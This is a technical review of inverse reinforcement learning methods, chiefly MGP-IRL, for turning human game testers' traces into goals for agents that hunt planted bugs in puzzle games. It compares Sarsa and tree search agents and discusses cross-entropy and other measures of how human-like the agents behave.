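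| Shehab and colleagues | A reward function for a stretch of time | The fewest changes that explain the behaviour | The time step | To the same grid with new barriers, if the rewards share features |
| HIQL | A reward for each action in each state | The researcher, with help from BIC | The current goal | No |
| SWIRL | A reward for each action after the last L states | The researcher, with help from held-out traces | The current goal and state | No |
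| PRISM | A reward for each action in each state | The researcher | A summary of the trace so far | No |
| MGP-IRL | Weighted kinds of contact, each with a criterion | κ_T and the data | The fit of the current segment when learning, and the criteria when playing | Yes |

HIQL, SWIRL and PRISM attach their rewards to the nodes of one maze. "Go to the water" means "go to this node", so the goal is as hard to transfer to a new maze as a BNIRL subgoal. PRISM's robot states come from images and can recur in different scenes, so PRISM could recognise similar phases with different objects. But Sheng and colleagues didn't have a robot pursue the learned rewards in a new scene.

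None of these later studies used recordings of game testers. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) comes closest to studying a game. Its tests include Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, as well as a gridworld and mice. Its method builds changing rewards from reusable patterns of behaviour, but it recovers the rewards themselves only in settings with discrete states.

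Testers' traces would also give these methods much less data. The mouse data contain 119,000 steps in a single maze. Ariyurek and colleagues' 427 traces contain roughly 26,000 moves across 12 levels, judging by the average lengths in Arıyürek's thesis. There are so many possible interaction states that a table with a separate reward for each one would stay almost empty.

A version for testers would have to combine MGP-IRL's features with goals shared across traces, as in HIQL. It could then use wall strikes from three different levels to fit one goal for striking walls. The chance of leaving that goal could depend on the share of walls already struck, which would require storing a single number rather than a record of every square.

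## Playing learned goals on new levels and finding bugs

After MGP-IRL turns a tester's traces into goals, an agent can pursue those goals on another level. For example, MGP-IRL might split a trace into one goal for striking walls and trying the locked door, and another for striking the key.

On the new level, the agent starts with the goal for the walls and the door. It loses 1 point if it strikes the key at this stage, because that interaction matches no feature in the current goal. Once the agent has met the goal, the program clears the interaction state and switches to the goal for the key, leaving the board unchanged.

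This mostly preserves the tester's order but doesn't guarantee it. If the key in the new level is in a narrow corridor on the way to the door, the agent may have to pick it up before reaching the door, and then it can't test the locked door without the key.

### The completion bonus

The agent also earns a bonus for progress towards the whole goal. The program works out how much of each criterion the agent has met, from 0 to 1, and multiplies these shares to get the goal's completion, C. In the formula that Ariyurek and colleagues published in 2020, a move that changes the completion from C to C′ earns

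bonus = 10^C′ − 10^C

Suppose the goal requires nine walls and one door, and the agent tries the door first. Completion stays at 0 until the agent strikes a wall.

| Walls struck after trying the door | Completion | 10^C | Bonus for the latest wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | None |
| 1 | 1/9 | 1.29 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 5/9 | 3.59 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 1 | 10.00 | 2.26 |

The bonus for each wall grows as the agent gets closer to finishing. If the agent strikes all nine walls before it tries the door, it gets no bonus for the walls and 9 points for the door. The total is 9 points either way, before discounting. Because of the multiplication, an agent can't make up for ignoring the door by striking more walls.

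The team's 2019 paper defines the bonus only as 10^C. An agent that received this amount after every move could stop after the eighth wall and keep earning 7.74 points a move, so it might never finish. The 2020 version gives the bonus only for progress.

Arıyürek explains that when the agent runs out of moves, the program accepts a partly completed goal. The team set the minimum completion at 0.01. In the example, the door and a single wall give 0.11, which is enough. Three features at one ninth each would give only 0.0014, and the agent would fail.

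Such a low minimum makes sense because some criteria cannot be fully met on a new level. But it also lets an agent move on after striking one wall where the tester struck nine, with only the rewards as an incentive to do more.

Ariyurek and colleagues chose to stop the agent when it fails a goal, though the software also lets it go on to the next one. Stopping shows a developer where the agent got stuck, which may be where a bug is. However, one impossible goal early in the sequence prevents all the later tests from running. Even an agent with a 95% chance of completing each goal would get through ten in a row only about 60% of the time.

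### Learning the level or searching ahead

Sarsa(λ) and Monte Carlo tree search use the same features and bonus in different ways. Because Sarsa(λ) replays the whole level, it can gradually learn that an early detour leads to a much later bonus. With the team's settings (λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.95), a correction shrinks by 24% with each move back. A move made ten steps before the bonus gets about 6% of the correction on the first pass, and later passes add to that.

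Tree search simulates only eight moves beyond the edge of the search tree. If the door is 20 moves away, most simulations end before they reach it, so the agent relies mostly on the small reward for stepping on new floor squares.

The search scores positions by the test goal instead of the game's own points. Those points would be a poor guide when a bug makes winning impossible or a test requires losing.

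Some bugs let the avatar leave the board. The interaction state does not include squares outside the board, so the program treated everything there as floor. This caused problems in training, including values that did not converge, and the team added a penalty for wandering outside.

### Goals without human data

To judge whether the human traces were useful, the team needed agents that did without them. The synthetic agent gets its goals from the game scenario graph, the developer's map of permitted situations and changes. The program creates them in four steps:

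1. It lists every path through the graph. This is possible because the graphs for these games have no loops.
2. It replaces each step on a path with the matching feature, such as "avatar without key touches key".
3. It makes a list of other possible contacts by combining objects, types of action and avatar states. The first object has to be one that can move.
4. It copies the path many times and inserts one of these extra contacts into each copy.

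In the key-and-door game, the only winning path is to touch the key and then enter the door. One copy of this path might have the agent strike the key first, and another might have it walk into a wall between the two steps. A path with M features, combined with a list of K extra contacts, gives at most M × K + 1 sequences, including the original. Each feature becomes a separate goal, so the agent follows the path in order.

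The program inserts only one extra contact per copy because one bug can hide another. For example, if striking the key crashes the game, the agent never reaches the wall.

The baseline agent follows the same paths without the extra contacts. It plays as the designers expect a player to, so any bugs that only the synthetic agent finds should be found because of the extra contacts.

### Three games with planted bugs

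The team tested the agents on four levels each of Games A, B and C, and planted 45 bugs in total. The published percentages are consistent with 10 different bugs in Game A, 21 in Game B and 10 in Game C. The remaining four may be repeats, since the team counted a bug once even if it occurred several times.

Some bugs appear only after several specific actions. In the rules for the first level of Game A, striking the door while holding the key replaces the door with an identical-looking one. The avatar can't open the new door by walking into it, but a second strike destroys it and wins the level. The baseline agent has no goal that involves striking doors, but the synthetic agent can have one. Its repetition limit for doors is 2, so it is rewarded for both strikes.

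Other bugs involve pushing objects. On the second level of Game B, the avatar can push the water bucket onto the key or into a certain wall. On the first level of Game C, it can push the left half of the key into the fake wall, though the right half stops there as it should. An agent therefore has to move the left half to that wall to expose the bug.

The 15 testers, who could replay levels and switch between games freely, produced 118 traces in Game A, 173 in Game B and 136 in Game C. Each agent tested a level using goals learned from its tester's play on the other three levels. Sarsa used the goals from all three likelihood thresholds (0.0, 0.5 and 1.0), but tree search used only those from the 0.0 threshold.

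This design gives the agents more attempts than the people they learned from. If the program turns each trace into one goal sequence, an agent can play that sequence on three other levels:

| Test sequences | Game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 118 | 173 | 136 |
| Human-like agents (estimate) | 354 | 519 | 408 |
| Synthetic agent | 28 | 234 | 88 |

The team ran the tree search agents five times, which multiplies their attempts again. It ran Sarsa only once.

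### What each group found

The table shows the share of bugs that each group found, with the probable number of bugs in brackets. The human results combine the bugs found by all 15 testers, and the human-like results combine those found by the 15 agents that learned from them. The human-like agents used a threshold of 0.0.

| Group | Game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 90% (9) | 100% (21) | 90% (9) |
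| Human-like Sarsa | 100% (10) | 90% (19) | 70% (7) |
| Human-like tree search, five runs combined | 100% (10) | 90% (19) | 90% (9) |
| Synthetic Sarsa | 100% (10) | 76% (16) | 70% (7) |
| Synthetic tree search, five runs combined | 100% (10) | 76% (16) | 80% (8) |
| Baseline Sarsa | 30% (3) | 43% (9) | 10% (1) |

In Game A, the human-like Sarsa agents found a bug that all 15 testers had missed. This is possible because an agent may try something on one level that its tester tried only on another. For example, a tester who struck the door on level 2 may not have thought of doing so on level 1. The extra attempts probably helped too. The agents fell about ten points short of the humans in Game B and 20 points short in Game C.

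The clearest difference is between the baseline and synthetic agents. With Sarsa, the baseline agent found about 13 of the 41 different bugs, while the synthetic agent found about 33. Both followed the same paths, so most of the bugs appeared only when an agent did something the design didn't require.

The human traces made less difference. With Sarsa, the human-like agents found three more bugs than the synthetic agent, all in Game B, and tied with it in the other two games. The synthetic agent also used fewer tests. It found every bug in Game A with 28 sequences, while the human-like agents used about 354. A studio with a good scenario graph might therefore gain little from collecting traces for a game this simple. Without a graph, a studio could get goals from traces instead, although the test oracle still uses the graph to check the game's behaviour.

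Raising the likelihood threshold never improved the bug finding of the human-like Sarsa agents, and a threshold of 0.0 gave the best results for individuals and the group. This supports splitting traces into several goals. But the team chose the threshold on the same three games it used for the comparison, so the advantage could be smaller on a new game.

### One tester at a time

The group found far more bugs than individual testers did because different people tried different things. The 95% confidence intervals for individual testers' average scores were 43–56% in Game A, 30–46% in Game B and 27–44% in Game C.

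Some bugs must also have been much harder to find than others. If each tester had a 35% chance of finding any given bug in Game C, all 15 would miss a particular bug only about once in 640 cases, but they all missed one of the ten bugs.

The human-like Sarsa agents usually did better individually than the testers they learned from. In Game A, they were at least as good. In Game B, their average was higher, although none matched the best human. In Game C, they improved on the individual scores for all but one tester. The human-like tree search agents had lower average scores than the testers in Game C, even though their combined total was as high.

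These comparisons don't adjust for the number of attempts. An average tester played about 12 sessions in Game B, while the corresponding agent could play about 35 sequences. Ariyurek and colleagues also report that the synthetic agent beat most individual testers, but it had 234 sequences in that game. The results show that an agent can add to one person's testing by repeating it on other levels, but not that the agent tests better per attempt.

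The baseline agent outscored about half of the individual testers in Game B, although it tried nothing unusual. Game B has the most complicated scenario graphs, with a different one for each level. A program can easily list every path through them, but a person would find this tedious, and the team concludes that the testers who scored below the agent missed some of the intended routes.

### Making tree search more reliable

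Tree search found fewer bugs than Sarsa in an average run, but different runs found different bugs. In Game A, one human-like tree search agent found every bug on its own, while its Sarsa counterpart missed some. The difference came from fake walls. The tester hadn't checked every wall, but tree search ran into a fake one by chance in some runs.

In 2020, Ariyurek and colleagues tried to improve tree search, using the same games, bugs and traces. They compared five versions:

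- The basic version shares information between branches that lead to the same state, and scores positions by the test goal.
- MixMax adds a preference for actions with a high best result. An action's score becomes 75% of its average result plus 25% of its best one. If five simulations score 0, 0, 0, 0 and 9, the action gets 3.6 instead of 1.8.
- Fast expansion reuses the search tree from the previous move. It keeps the average score of each old branch that the search selects again, but counts it as a single visit, so new results can quickly outweigh it.
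- Boltzmann rollouts choose higher-scoring moves more often during simulations, instead of choosing at random.
- Single-player search gives extra weight to branches with varied results or few visits. With the team's settings, this adds about 100 points to a branch after one visit and 10 after 100 visits. The search therefore spreads out widely before it settles on anything.

The team gave each version either 40 or 300 milliseconds per move and ran it five times. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the average share of bugs that the human-like agents found in a run:

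| Version | Game B, 40 ms | Game B, 300 ms | Game C, 40 ms | Game C, 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 67–73% | 76–84% | 60–68% | 68–90% |
| MixMax | 75–83% | 79–87% | 58–88% | 68–92% |
| Fast expansion | 77–87% | 77–82% | 72–80% | 76–94% |
| Boltzmann rollouts | 76–82% | 77–82% | 56–70% | 74–80% |
| Single-player | 72–83% | 81–85% | 70–92% | 76–94% |
| Sarsa, one run | 90.5% | 90.5% | 70% | 70% |

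In Game A, the basic, MixMax and single-player versions of the search found every bug in all five runs at 300 milliseconds. Ariyurek and colleagues consider single-player search at 300 milliseconds the best choice for human-like agents. Its lead is small, and with only five runs each, the intervals for several versions overlap.

Extra time helped the basic version most. Fast expansion did well at 40 milliseconds because it reused its search tree instead of starting over each time, but extra time didn't help it in Game B. The team suggests that reusing the tree makes the search less random, which is a disadvantage when chance helps uncover bugs.

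None of the versions matched Sarsa in Game B, but in Game C they all had a higher average than Sarsa at 300 milliseconds per move. They also need much less computing time. A typical single-player sequence in Game C has about 87 moves, which takes around 26 seconds at that speed, compared with up to six hours for Sarsa. A developer could run the search many times and combine the results in the time one long Sarsa run takes.

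With synthetic goals, tree search did worse. At 300 milliseconds, fast expansion found 61–74% of the bugs in Game B and 50–66% in Game C, while synthetic Sarsa found 76% and 70%. The other versions of tree search also had lower averages than Sarsa in both games. The team attributes this to synthetic goals lying deeper in the search tree, where short simulations are less likely to reach them.

The results may also depend on the computer, because a faster processor can fit more simulations into 300 milliseconds. The basic version has the same main components as the team's 2019 search agent, but in 2020 it ran on a newer processor and used simulations of six moves instead of eight. Anyone repeating the study would also have to choose between two values for the exploration setting, because the 2020 paper gives 0.95 for most versions and Arıyürek's thesis gives 3.

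### Small games and invented bugs

There are only ten different bugs in Games A and C, so each bug counts for ten percentage points. The human-like agents' lead over the testers in Game A comes from one bug, found in a single run of Sarsa. The team didn't repeat the experiment with other testers or another set of bugs, so we can't tell how much the ranking would change.

The planted bugs also suit the method, because most of them affect what happens when two objects meet, and the agents earn rewards for making objects meet. Ariyurek and colleagues used a published classification of game bugs to add variety, but these agents would have much more trouble finding a bug that depends on waiting or on the speed of an action.

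A random agent would have been a useful comparison. The team left out tools that generate random input because they are meant for stress-testing a game's interface. But Game A has only 42 squares, and by a rough estimate the human-like Sarsa agents made about 15,000 moves in it, so a random agent making that many moves might have found some of the same bugs. Comparison with the baseline agent can't rule this out, because that agent makes few moves and follows the intended paths.

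Later studies have used larger games and real bugs. In *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing*, the language-model agent TITAN played 20 tasks in two commercial online role-playing games. The tasks contained nine bugs the developers had recorded over six months. TITAN detected 82% of them, compared with about 18% for three professional testers who were new to the games. About 30% of its alarms were false.

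The testers in that study completed every task but visited only 27% of the possible game states in one game and 41% in the other, while TITAN visited more than 70% in both. These testers had task descriptions to follow, whereas Ariyurek and colleagues' testers had no directions and could replay levels freely. This difference may partly explain why people did so much worse against TITAN than in the three puzzle games.

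Language-model agents can also explore games they have never seen. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026) describes an agent from Riot Games that completes the main quest of an unpublished 3D role-playing game without a walkthrough. It plays for more than 45 minutes and writes a ticket when it suspects a bug. It needs no human traces or training on the game, but developers must give it tools to read the game state and carry out actions.

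## Measuring whether an agent behaves like a human tester

An agent can find as many bugs as a human tester without testing in the same way, so Ariyurek and colleagues also measured how closely their human-like agents resembled the people they learned from.

"Human-like" can mean several things here. Suppose a tester strikes three walls, tries the locked door and then takes the key. One of the three walls has a bug and disappears when the avatar strikes it without the key. Four imaginary agents test the same level:

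| What the agent does | Same frequencies | Same order | Same bug found | Taken for a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries the door first, then strikes the same walls and takes the key | Yes | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Follows the tester's order but strikes three other walls | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Strikes the faulty wall once and stops | No | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Repeats the tester's exact moves at 50 moves a second | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

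Ariyurek and colleagues measured the frequencies and counted the bugs. They didn't measure order directly or ask anyone to watch the agents. Their counts show how many bugs each group found, but not how many of those bugs both groups found. In Game A, for example, the human-like Sarsa agents found a bug that every tester had missed.

### Comparing frequencies

To compare an agent with its tester, the team replayed both traces and listed the contacts in each. They then sorted the contacts into bins by the two objects involved, the type of action and the avatar state.

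The team left out position and direction because both depend heavily on the level's layout, so hitting a wall in the top row from below counts the same as hitting one on the left from the side.

*A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), by contrast, compares only positions. It divides the playing field into bins and marks those that contain more than 10 recorded positions of human players. An agent scores higher if more of its route lies in the marked bins. This works when everyone plays on the same field, but it would be of little use for an agent that has moved to a new level.

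In Ariyurek and colleagues' measure, the share of contacts in each bin gives one distribution for the tester, p, and another for the agent, q. They compare the two using cross-entropy. They don't print the formula, but the standard one is

H(p, q) = −Σ_i p_i log q_i

A lower score means the agent behaves more like the tester. The penalty is greatest when the agent neglects a kind of contact that the tester made often.

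Suppose a tester strikes walls eight times and touches the key twice, so p is 0.8 for walls and 0.2 for the key. If an agent makes five contacts of each kind, its score with natural logarithms is −0.8 ln 0.5 − 0.2 ln 0.5, or 0.69. Other agents would score as follows:

| Agent's contacts | Share of walls and key | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 walls, 2 keys | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 24 walls, 6 keys | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.50 |
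| 19 walls, 1 key | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 5 walls, 5 keys | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 walls, 8 keys | 0.20 and 0.80 | 1.33 |

The second agent does three times as much testing as the first but gets the same score, because the score depends only on the proportions. The order of the contacts matters only when it changes the avatar's state. For example, trying the door before taking the key goes into a different bin from trying it afterwards.

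A measure could include more context by comparing what two players do in similar situations. Lin (2025) develops such a measure in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*. It groups game states into a limited number of categories and compares the players' actions within each category.

### The lowest possible score

A perfect copy of the tester in the example scores 0.50, which is the tester's own entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i. This is the lowest cross-entropy any agent can get, and it is higher for people whose contacts are more varied.

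The minimum score is different for each tester. It is 0.69 for a second tester who divides their contacts equally between walls and keys, so a perfect copy of this tester would score worse than the agent with 19 wall strikes and one key did against the first tester.

The scores can therefore rank agents that imitate the same tester, but they can't show whether imitation worked better in one game than in another. Game C has more kinds of objects than Game A, so its testers may simply have had higher entropies. Subtracting the tester's entropy from each score would partly solve this, since a perfect copy would then always score zero.

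The measure also needs a rule for empty bins. If an agent never touches the key, its share for that bin is 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. The cross-entropy is then infinite, however well the agent matches the tester otherwise. Ariyurek and colleagues don't explain how they dealt with this, and the choice can make a large difference. For an agent that only strikes walls, the score against the first tester could be any of these:

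| Rule for the empty bin | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Treat the key's share as 0.01 | 0.93 |
| Treat the key's share as 0.001 | 1.38 |
| Leave the bin out | 0 |

Under the last rule, the agent that ignores the key beats a perfect copy.

Empty bins were probably common, since the agents played on unfamiliar levels and only half of the levels allowed sword strokes. The last level of Game B also lacked an object, which the team gives as a reason for the higher scores in that game.

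### What the scores showed

In all three games, the Sarsa agents were closest to their testers when MGP-IRL used a likelihood threshold of 0. The average cross-entropy rose with the threshold, although the differences were small in Games B and C.

Splitting a trace into ordered goals can improve even a score that mostly ignores order. One likely reason is that an agent with a single large goal may skip the locked door, which leaves a bin empty.

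The 2019 paper also notes that the tree search agents made more moves than Sarsa and concludes that their cross-entropy was "lower in all three experiments". Lower cross-entropy would make them more similar to the testers, which contradicts the paper's finding that Sarsa with a threshold of 0 was the closest in Game A.

The team's later figures point to a slip. In 2020, Ariyurek and colleagues stated that lower scores mean greater similarity and that Sarsa's sequences were more human-like. Every version of tree search scored higher than Sarsa in every game. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for Sarsa and for the best-scoring version of tree search:

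| Agent | Game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 0.27–0.37 | 0.57–0.69 | 0.69–0.82 |
| Best tree search | 0.53–0.61 | 0.98–1.06 | 0.98–1.05 |

Arıyürek repeats the remark about lower scores in the thesis, which also contains these figures. The word should almost certainly be "higher".

A second inconsistency appears in Game C. The 2019 paper puts the average for the Sarsa agents below 0.5, while the later interval is 0.69 to 0.82, and the thesis includes both. The team may have changed the logarithm or the rule for empty bins between the two studies, but neither paper mentions a change.

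The scores for Game A are also surprisingly low. An average of 0.32 means that the testers' own entropy averaged 0.32 at most. If the logarithms are natural, a tester with that entropy made about 90% of their contacts in a single bin. This seems unlikely for people who struck walls, tried doors and walked around both with and without the key. Base-10 logarithms would allow more variety. The team may also have left out empty bins or subtracted the testers' entropy.

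Using a different base for the logarithm wouldn't affect the ranking of the agents, but leaving out empty bins could. Sarsa makes fewer stray contacts than tree search, so it may leave more bins empty and score better as a result.

Even if the ranking is right, it is hard to tell how good the scores are. The team published cross-entropy only for the human-like agents, so we can't compare their scores with the synthetic agent's. It also didn't compare each agent with the other testers. If an agent resembled all 15 people equally well, it would have learned how people test these games in general, but not how one person does.

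People don't repeat themselves exactly, so comparing a tester's traces from two levels would show how much similarity to expect from an agent. *CogniPlay* (2025) makes a similar point about board games, where researchers often count how many of a program's moves match a human's. A perfect match is unrealistic, but the consistency of the human data gives an estimate of the highest achievable score.

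### Trace length

Because cross-entropy ignores the amount of testing, the team also looked at the number of moves. These are the 95% confidence intervals for the average length of a trace:

| Group | Game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 41–59 | 39–50 | 75–100 |
| Human-like Sarsa | 39–48 | 48–53 | 98–110 |
| Human-like single-player tree search, 300 ms | 69–76 | 64–69 | 83–92 |
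| Synthetic Sarsa | 32–50 | 76–89 | 129–148 |
| Baseline Sarsa | 7–15 | 13–22 | 30–65 |

Ariyurek and colleagues compared the distributions of the lengths as well as their averages. In their charts, the human-like agents' distributions were shaped like the testers', while the synthetic agent's looked quite different. They concluded that the synthetic approach was "non-human, as expected".

The averages support this in Games B and C but not in Game A, where the synthetic Sarsa agent's interval overlaps the testers'. The shapes were compared only by eye, with no statistical test.

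The human-like agents probably resemble human testers partly because they use criteria learned from those testers, which help determine how long the agents play. The synthetic agent has to fully meet the criteria for the steps on its path, even if a human tester would not.

Trace length and contact frequencies can also rank agents differently. In Game C, the average trace length for single-player tree search falls within the testers' range, while Sarsa's traces tend to be longer. But Sarsa's mix of contacts is much closer to the testers', with a cross-entropy of 0.69 to 0.82, compared with 1.19 to 1.26 for tree search.

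### What viewers notice

Someone watching an agent may notice things that none of these measures include. Zambetta, Luo and colleagues tested this in *Learning a Super Mario Controller from Examples of Human Play* (2014) with a program that learned from one expert player. They recorded the expert completing each of four levels of a Super Mario game six times, then used Abbeel and Ng's method of matching feature counts.

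The program closely matched the expert on most of the features the team published. Its discounted count for killing enemies by stomping on them was 9.42, compared with 9.35 for the expert. For jumping, the counts were 1.75 and 1.74.

The team then showed clips of both players to 70 people with gaming experience and asked whether the play was human-like:

| Player in the clip | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
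|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 26% | 14% | 60% |
| Human expert | 66% | 14% | 20% |

Only 18 people thought the program's play was human-like, despite the similar feature counts. This was about the same share as for the best entry in a 2012 competition for human-like Mario programs. The viewers weren't very reliable judges, though, since 14 of them said the real human's play wasn't human-like.

The choice of clip may have mattered too. Two of the four groups of viewers saw the program play in a fairly empty part of the game. Of these viewers, 21% found it human-like, compared with 33% of the others. These viewers also gave the human lower ratings than the others did, so the clip of the program can't be the whole explanation.

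Zambetta and colleagues suspect that part of the problem was that the program always takes the same action in the same state. They give the example of a player who runs into a wall ten times before jumping over it. The program may learn that the player prefers running into the wall and do nothing else.

More recent studies have found better agreement between measurements and viewers' judgements. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) compares agents by how closely their movements match human recordings and by the judgements of 19 people. Agents that build their behaviour from short sequences of human actions did better in both comparisons.

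*Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026) is a follow-up in which 22 judges watched pairs of clips and chose the more human-like one. They chose the best agent in 54% of its comparisons and the human in 71%. However, the researchers drew each agent's clips from its top five of 25 runs, ranked partly by a measure of human-likeness, so the judges saw the agents' more human-like runs.

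The wording of the question also affects the results. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 9 of 15 participants picked the same agent out of three as the most human-like. But when they rated each agent separately, no agent averaged above the neutral point of the scale.

### A program as the judge

A program can also replace the viewer. In *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025) trained a neural network to distinguish people from bots in a turn-based tactical game. It achieved an F1 score of 0.92 out of 1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. An earlier model that used only 20 summary figures for each match scored 0.58.

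The new network processes the last 250 states of a match in order, so part of the improvement may come from patterns over time that totals don't capture. But it also learned from about 93,000 match records, while the earlier model learned from only 800 matches. A similar program for testers would have far less data, just the 427 human traces from Ariyurek and colleagues' study.

Świechowski and Ślęzak also list 13 difficulties in making agents human-like, several of which apply to testing. People play so differently that an agent trained on all of them will probably behave like an average player, who may not resemble any real one. Ariyurek and colleagues avoid this by learning separate goals for each tester. People also do things for fun, and a trace doesn't show whether a tester who strikes the key is checking a rule or just playing around.

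Human viewers would have to know what testing looks like. Someone expecting ordinary play could easily mistake a person who methodically strikes 20 walls for a bot. People who work with testers would probably be better judges.

### Being human-like and finding bugs

An agent that behaves more like the testers doesn't necessarily find more bugs. In Game B, with 40 milliseconds per move, tree search behaved less like the testers when it used MixMax, which favors moves with a high best result. Cross-entropy rose from 1.12–1.20 to 1.24–1.33, but the agents found more bugs on average.

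Ariyurek and colleagues note that the randomness that helps tree search find bugs also makes it behave less like the human tester. The likelihood threshold of 0 gave the best results for both similarity and bug finding, but this may be because splitting the goals improved similarity and bug finding separately.

The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* uses their study as an example of why researchers should measure how well an agent finds faults separately from how closely it behaves like a human player. A very unusual test can be good at exposing faults even if a studio learns little from it about how people will experience the game. Agents with varied playing styles can cover more of a game without being representative of its players.

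The right comparison depends on what the studio wants to know. A studio checking whether a wall is solid needs an agent that hits the wall, however strangely it behaves otherwise. But if the studio wants to know where beginners will get confused, it needs recordings of beginners, because a highly skilled agent may never run into their problems. Ariyurek and colleagues' agents learned from 15 people who knew they were testing, so even agents that copied all 15 perfectly wouldn't show how the public would play.

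## What the method assumes about demonstrations, and where it fails

For MGP-IRL to turn a tester's recorded moves into an agent that tests a new level as that person would, four things have to be true:

1. Within each goal segment, the tester chose nearly the best actions for some reward.
2. That reward is a weighted sum of the listed features.
3. A feature is worth the same wherever it occurs, on this level and on the next.
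4. A few traces represent the tester well enough, and the testers represent the people who will play the game.

Each of these assumptions fails in some common testing situations. A more basic problem is that it is hard to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make, and additional recordings can't resolve this.

### Slips, boredom and short segments

People who test without a plan press wrong keys, get bored and try things to see what happens. Ariyurek and colleagues concede that such play may not be close to optimal for any reward, which is partly why they split the traces.

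Splitting a play trace can explain almost any behavior if the segments are short enough. Suppose a bored tester picks one of five actions at random and bumps a wall. If that single move becomes a segment, it can be explained by a reward of 1 for bumping walls. With β at 5 and the other four actions worth nothing, the softmax rule gives the bump a probability of 97%, although the tester had only a 20% chance of making it. The good fit is not evidence that the tester meant to bump the wall.

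Random play is harder to mistake for intentional play over a sequence of 20 moves, because a reward function with only a few weights won't predict it much better than chance. A program could also require a goal to appear in more than one of a tester's traces before passing it to an agent. That would filter out many accidental bumps, but also any clever test the tester tried only once.

The softmax rule allows only for mistakes that are independent from one move to the next and that become rarer the more reward they lose. In Game C, a tester who pushes half of the key into a corner can't get it out again. Someone who plans only two moves ahead may do this on level after level, however much they want the key. To fit these repeated pushes, the program may lower the reward for the key or raise the reward for pushing halves around.

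Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this rule has explained human behaviour comparatively well in several data sets, but that repeated mistakes of the same kind distort the inferred rewards. Ariyurek and colleagues used the same β for all 15 testers and didn't report whether the rule fit their behaviour.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when demonstrations were scarce, its method did best with β set somewhat too low, which assumes a less reliable person than the real one. The experiments used small grid worlds, four values of β ranging from random behaviour to expert play, and 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. MGP-IRL fits each goal to part of a single trace, so a β below 5 might have been safer, although the experiments tested a different algorithm.

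Testers also learn as they play. Someone new to a game may strike everything at first, then go back to whatever reacted oddly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) analyses a person who has a fixed reward but discovers it only gradually. If we know only that the person's average loss per move shrinks towards zero, we can predict the best action well by guessing that it is the last one they took. But no method is guaranteed to find out how much better that action is than the others, and the total error in estimating this may keep growing in proportion to the number of moves.

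A program can also recover the sizes of the rewards under a stronger assumption, that the person follows the softmax rule and their estimates approach the true rewards quickly enough. It does this by choosing rewards that reproduce the frequencies of the person's past actions. Both results concern long records in which the person eventually settles down. A tester's trace in Game A has only about 50 moves, and a tester who has worked out what a wall does will probably leave it alone.

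### The open puzzle in Game C

In Game C, the tester can solve the puzzle by pushing the left half of the key to the right half, the right half to the left, or both to a convenient square. The method has trouble with this variety, which Ariyurek and colleagues attribute to their linear features.

Adding feature weights together can overvalue unnecessary moves. Suppose moving either half is enough to solve a level, so moving one or both should be worth 1 point. If the program gives "push left half" and "push right half" a weight of 1 each, moving both is worth 2. The agent then has a reason to push the second half even when moving the first would have been enough to join them. A third feature for moving both, with a weight of −1, would correct the total, but someone has to think of it in advance.

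MGP-IRL processes one trace at a time, so it doesn't usually have to combine two solutions, but it can train the agent to favor only one of them. If the tester pushed only the left half, the goal has no feature for pushing the right half, and the agent loses a point whenever it does so. This penalty is a poor incentive on a level where the left half starts in a corner.

A feature for whether the two halves touch would not favor any of the solutions. But MGP-IRL may put the pushes into separate goals, which the agent must complete before it gets any reward for joining the halves.

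It's hard to say how many bugs the agents missed because of this. The synthetic Sarsa agent missed as many bugs in Game C as the human-like agents did, although its goals came from the game's design and not from anyone's solution to the puzzle. Some of the misses therefore probably came from the difficulty of playing the game.

A neural network could represent rewards that a weighted sum can't, but it needs data. Rawat and Rust describe a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences, which a team fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. A puzzle on a board of 10 squares by 11 needs a far smaller network, but the testers produced only 136 traces of Game C to train one.

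### One wall that lets things through

A hypothetical level has 27 walls, one of which looks like the others but lets things through. A tester bumps into eight solid walls and walks through the ninth, then fetches a water bucket and pushes it into that wall to see whether the bucket also goes through.

MGP-IRL turns the last step into a feature for the bucket touching a wall. The tester tried this at one wall out of 27, so the criterion is 3.7%. On a new level with 40 walls, the agent fully meets the criterion by pushing the bucket into any one or two of them. If one of the 40 is fake and the agent picks two at random, it has a 5% chance of finding it. The agent can also keep testing the other walls for a smaller reward, long after a person would have stopped.

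The reward leaves out what the tester knew. Suppose the tester suspected from the start that exactly one wall was fake, and that seeing the bucket pass through a wall is worth 1 point. The expected value of pushing the bucket into a wall is then the probability that this wall is the fake one:

| Moment | Value at the ninth wall | Value at each other untried wall |
|---|---|---|
| Before any bumps | 0.037 | 0.037 |
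| After eight solid walls | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| After walking through the ninth | 1 | 0 |

The tester's beliefs changed, but their goal stayed the same. MGP-IRL learns a single weight for all walls from a push at a wall the tester already knew was fake, and the agent then applies that weight to walls nobody has tried.

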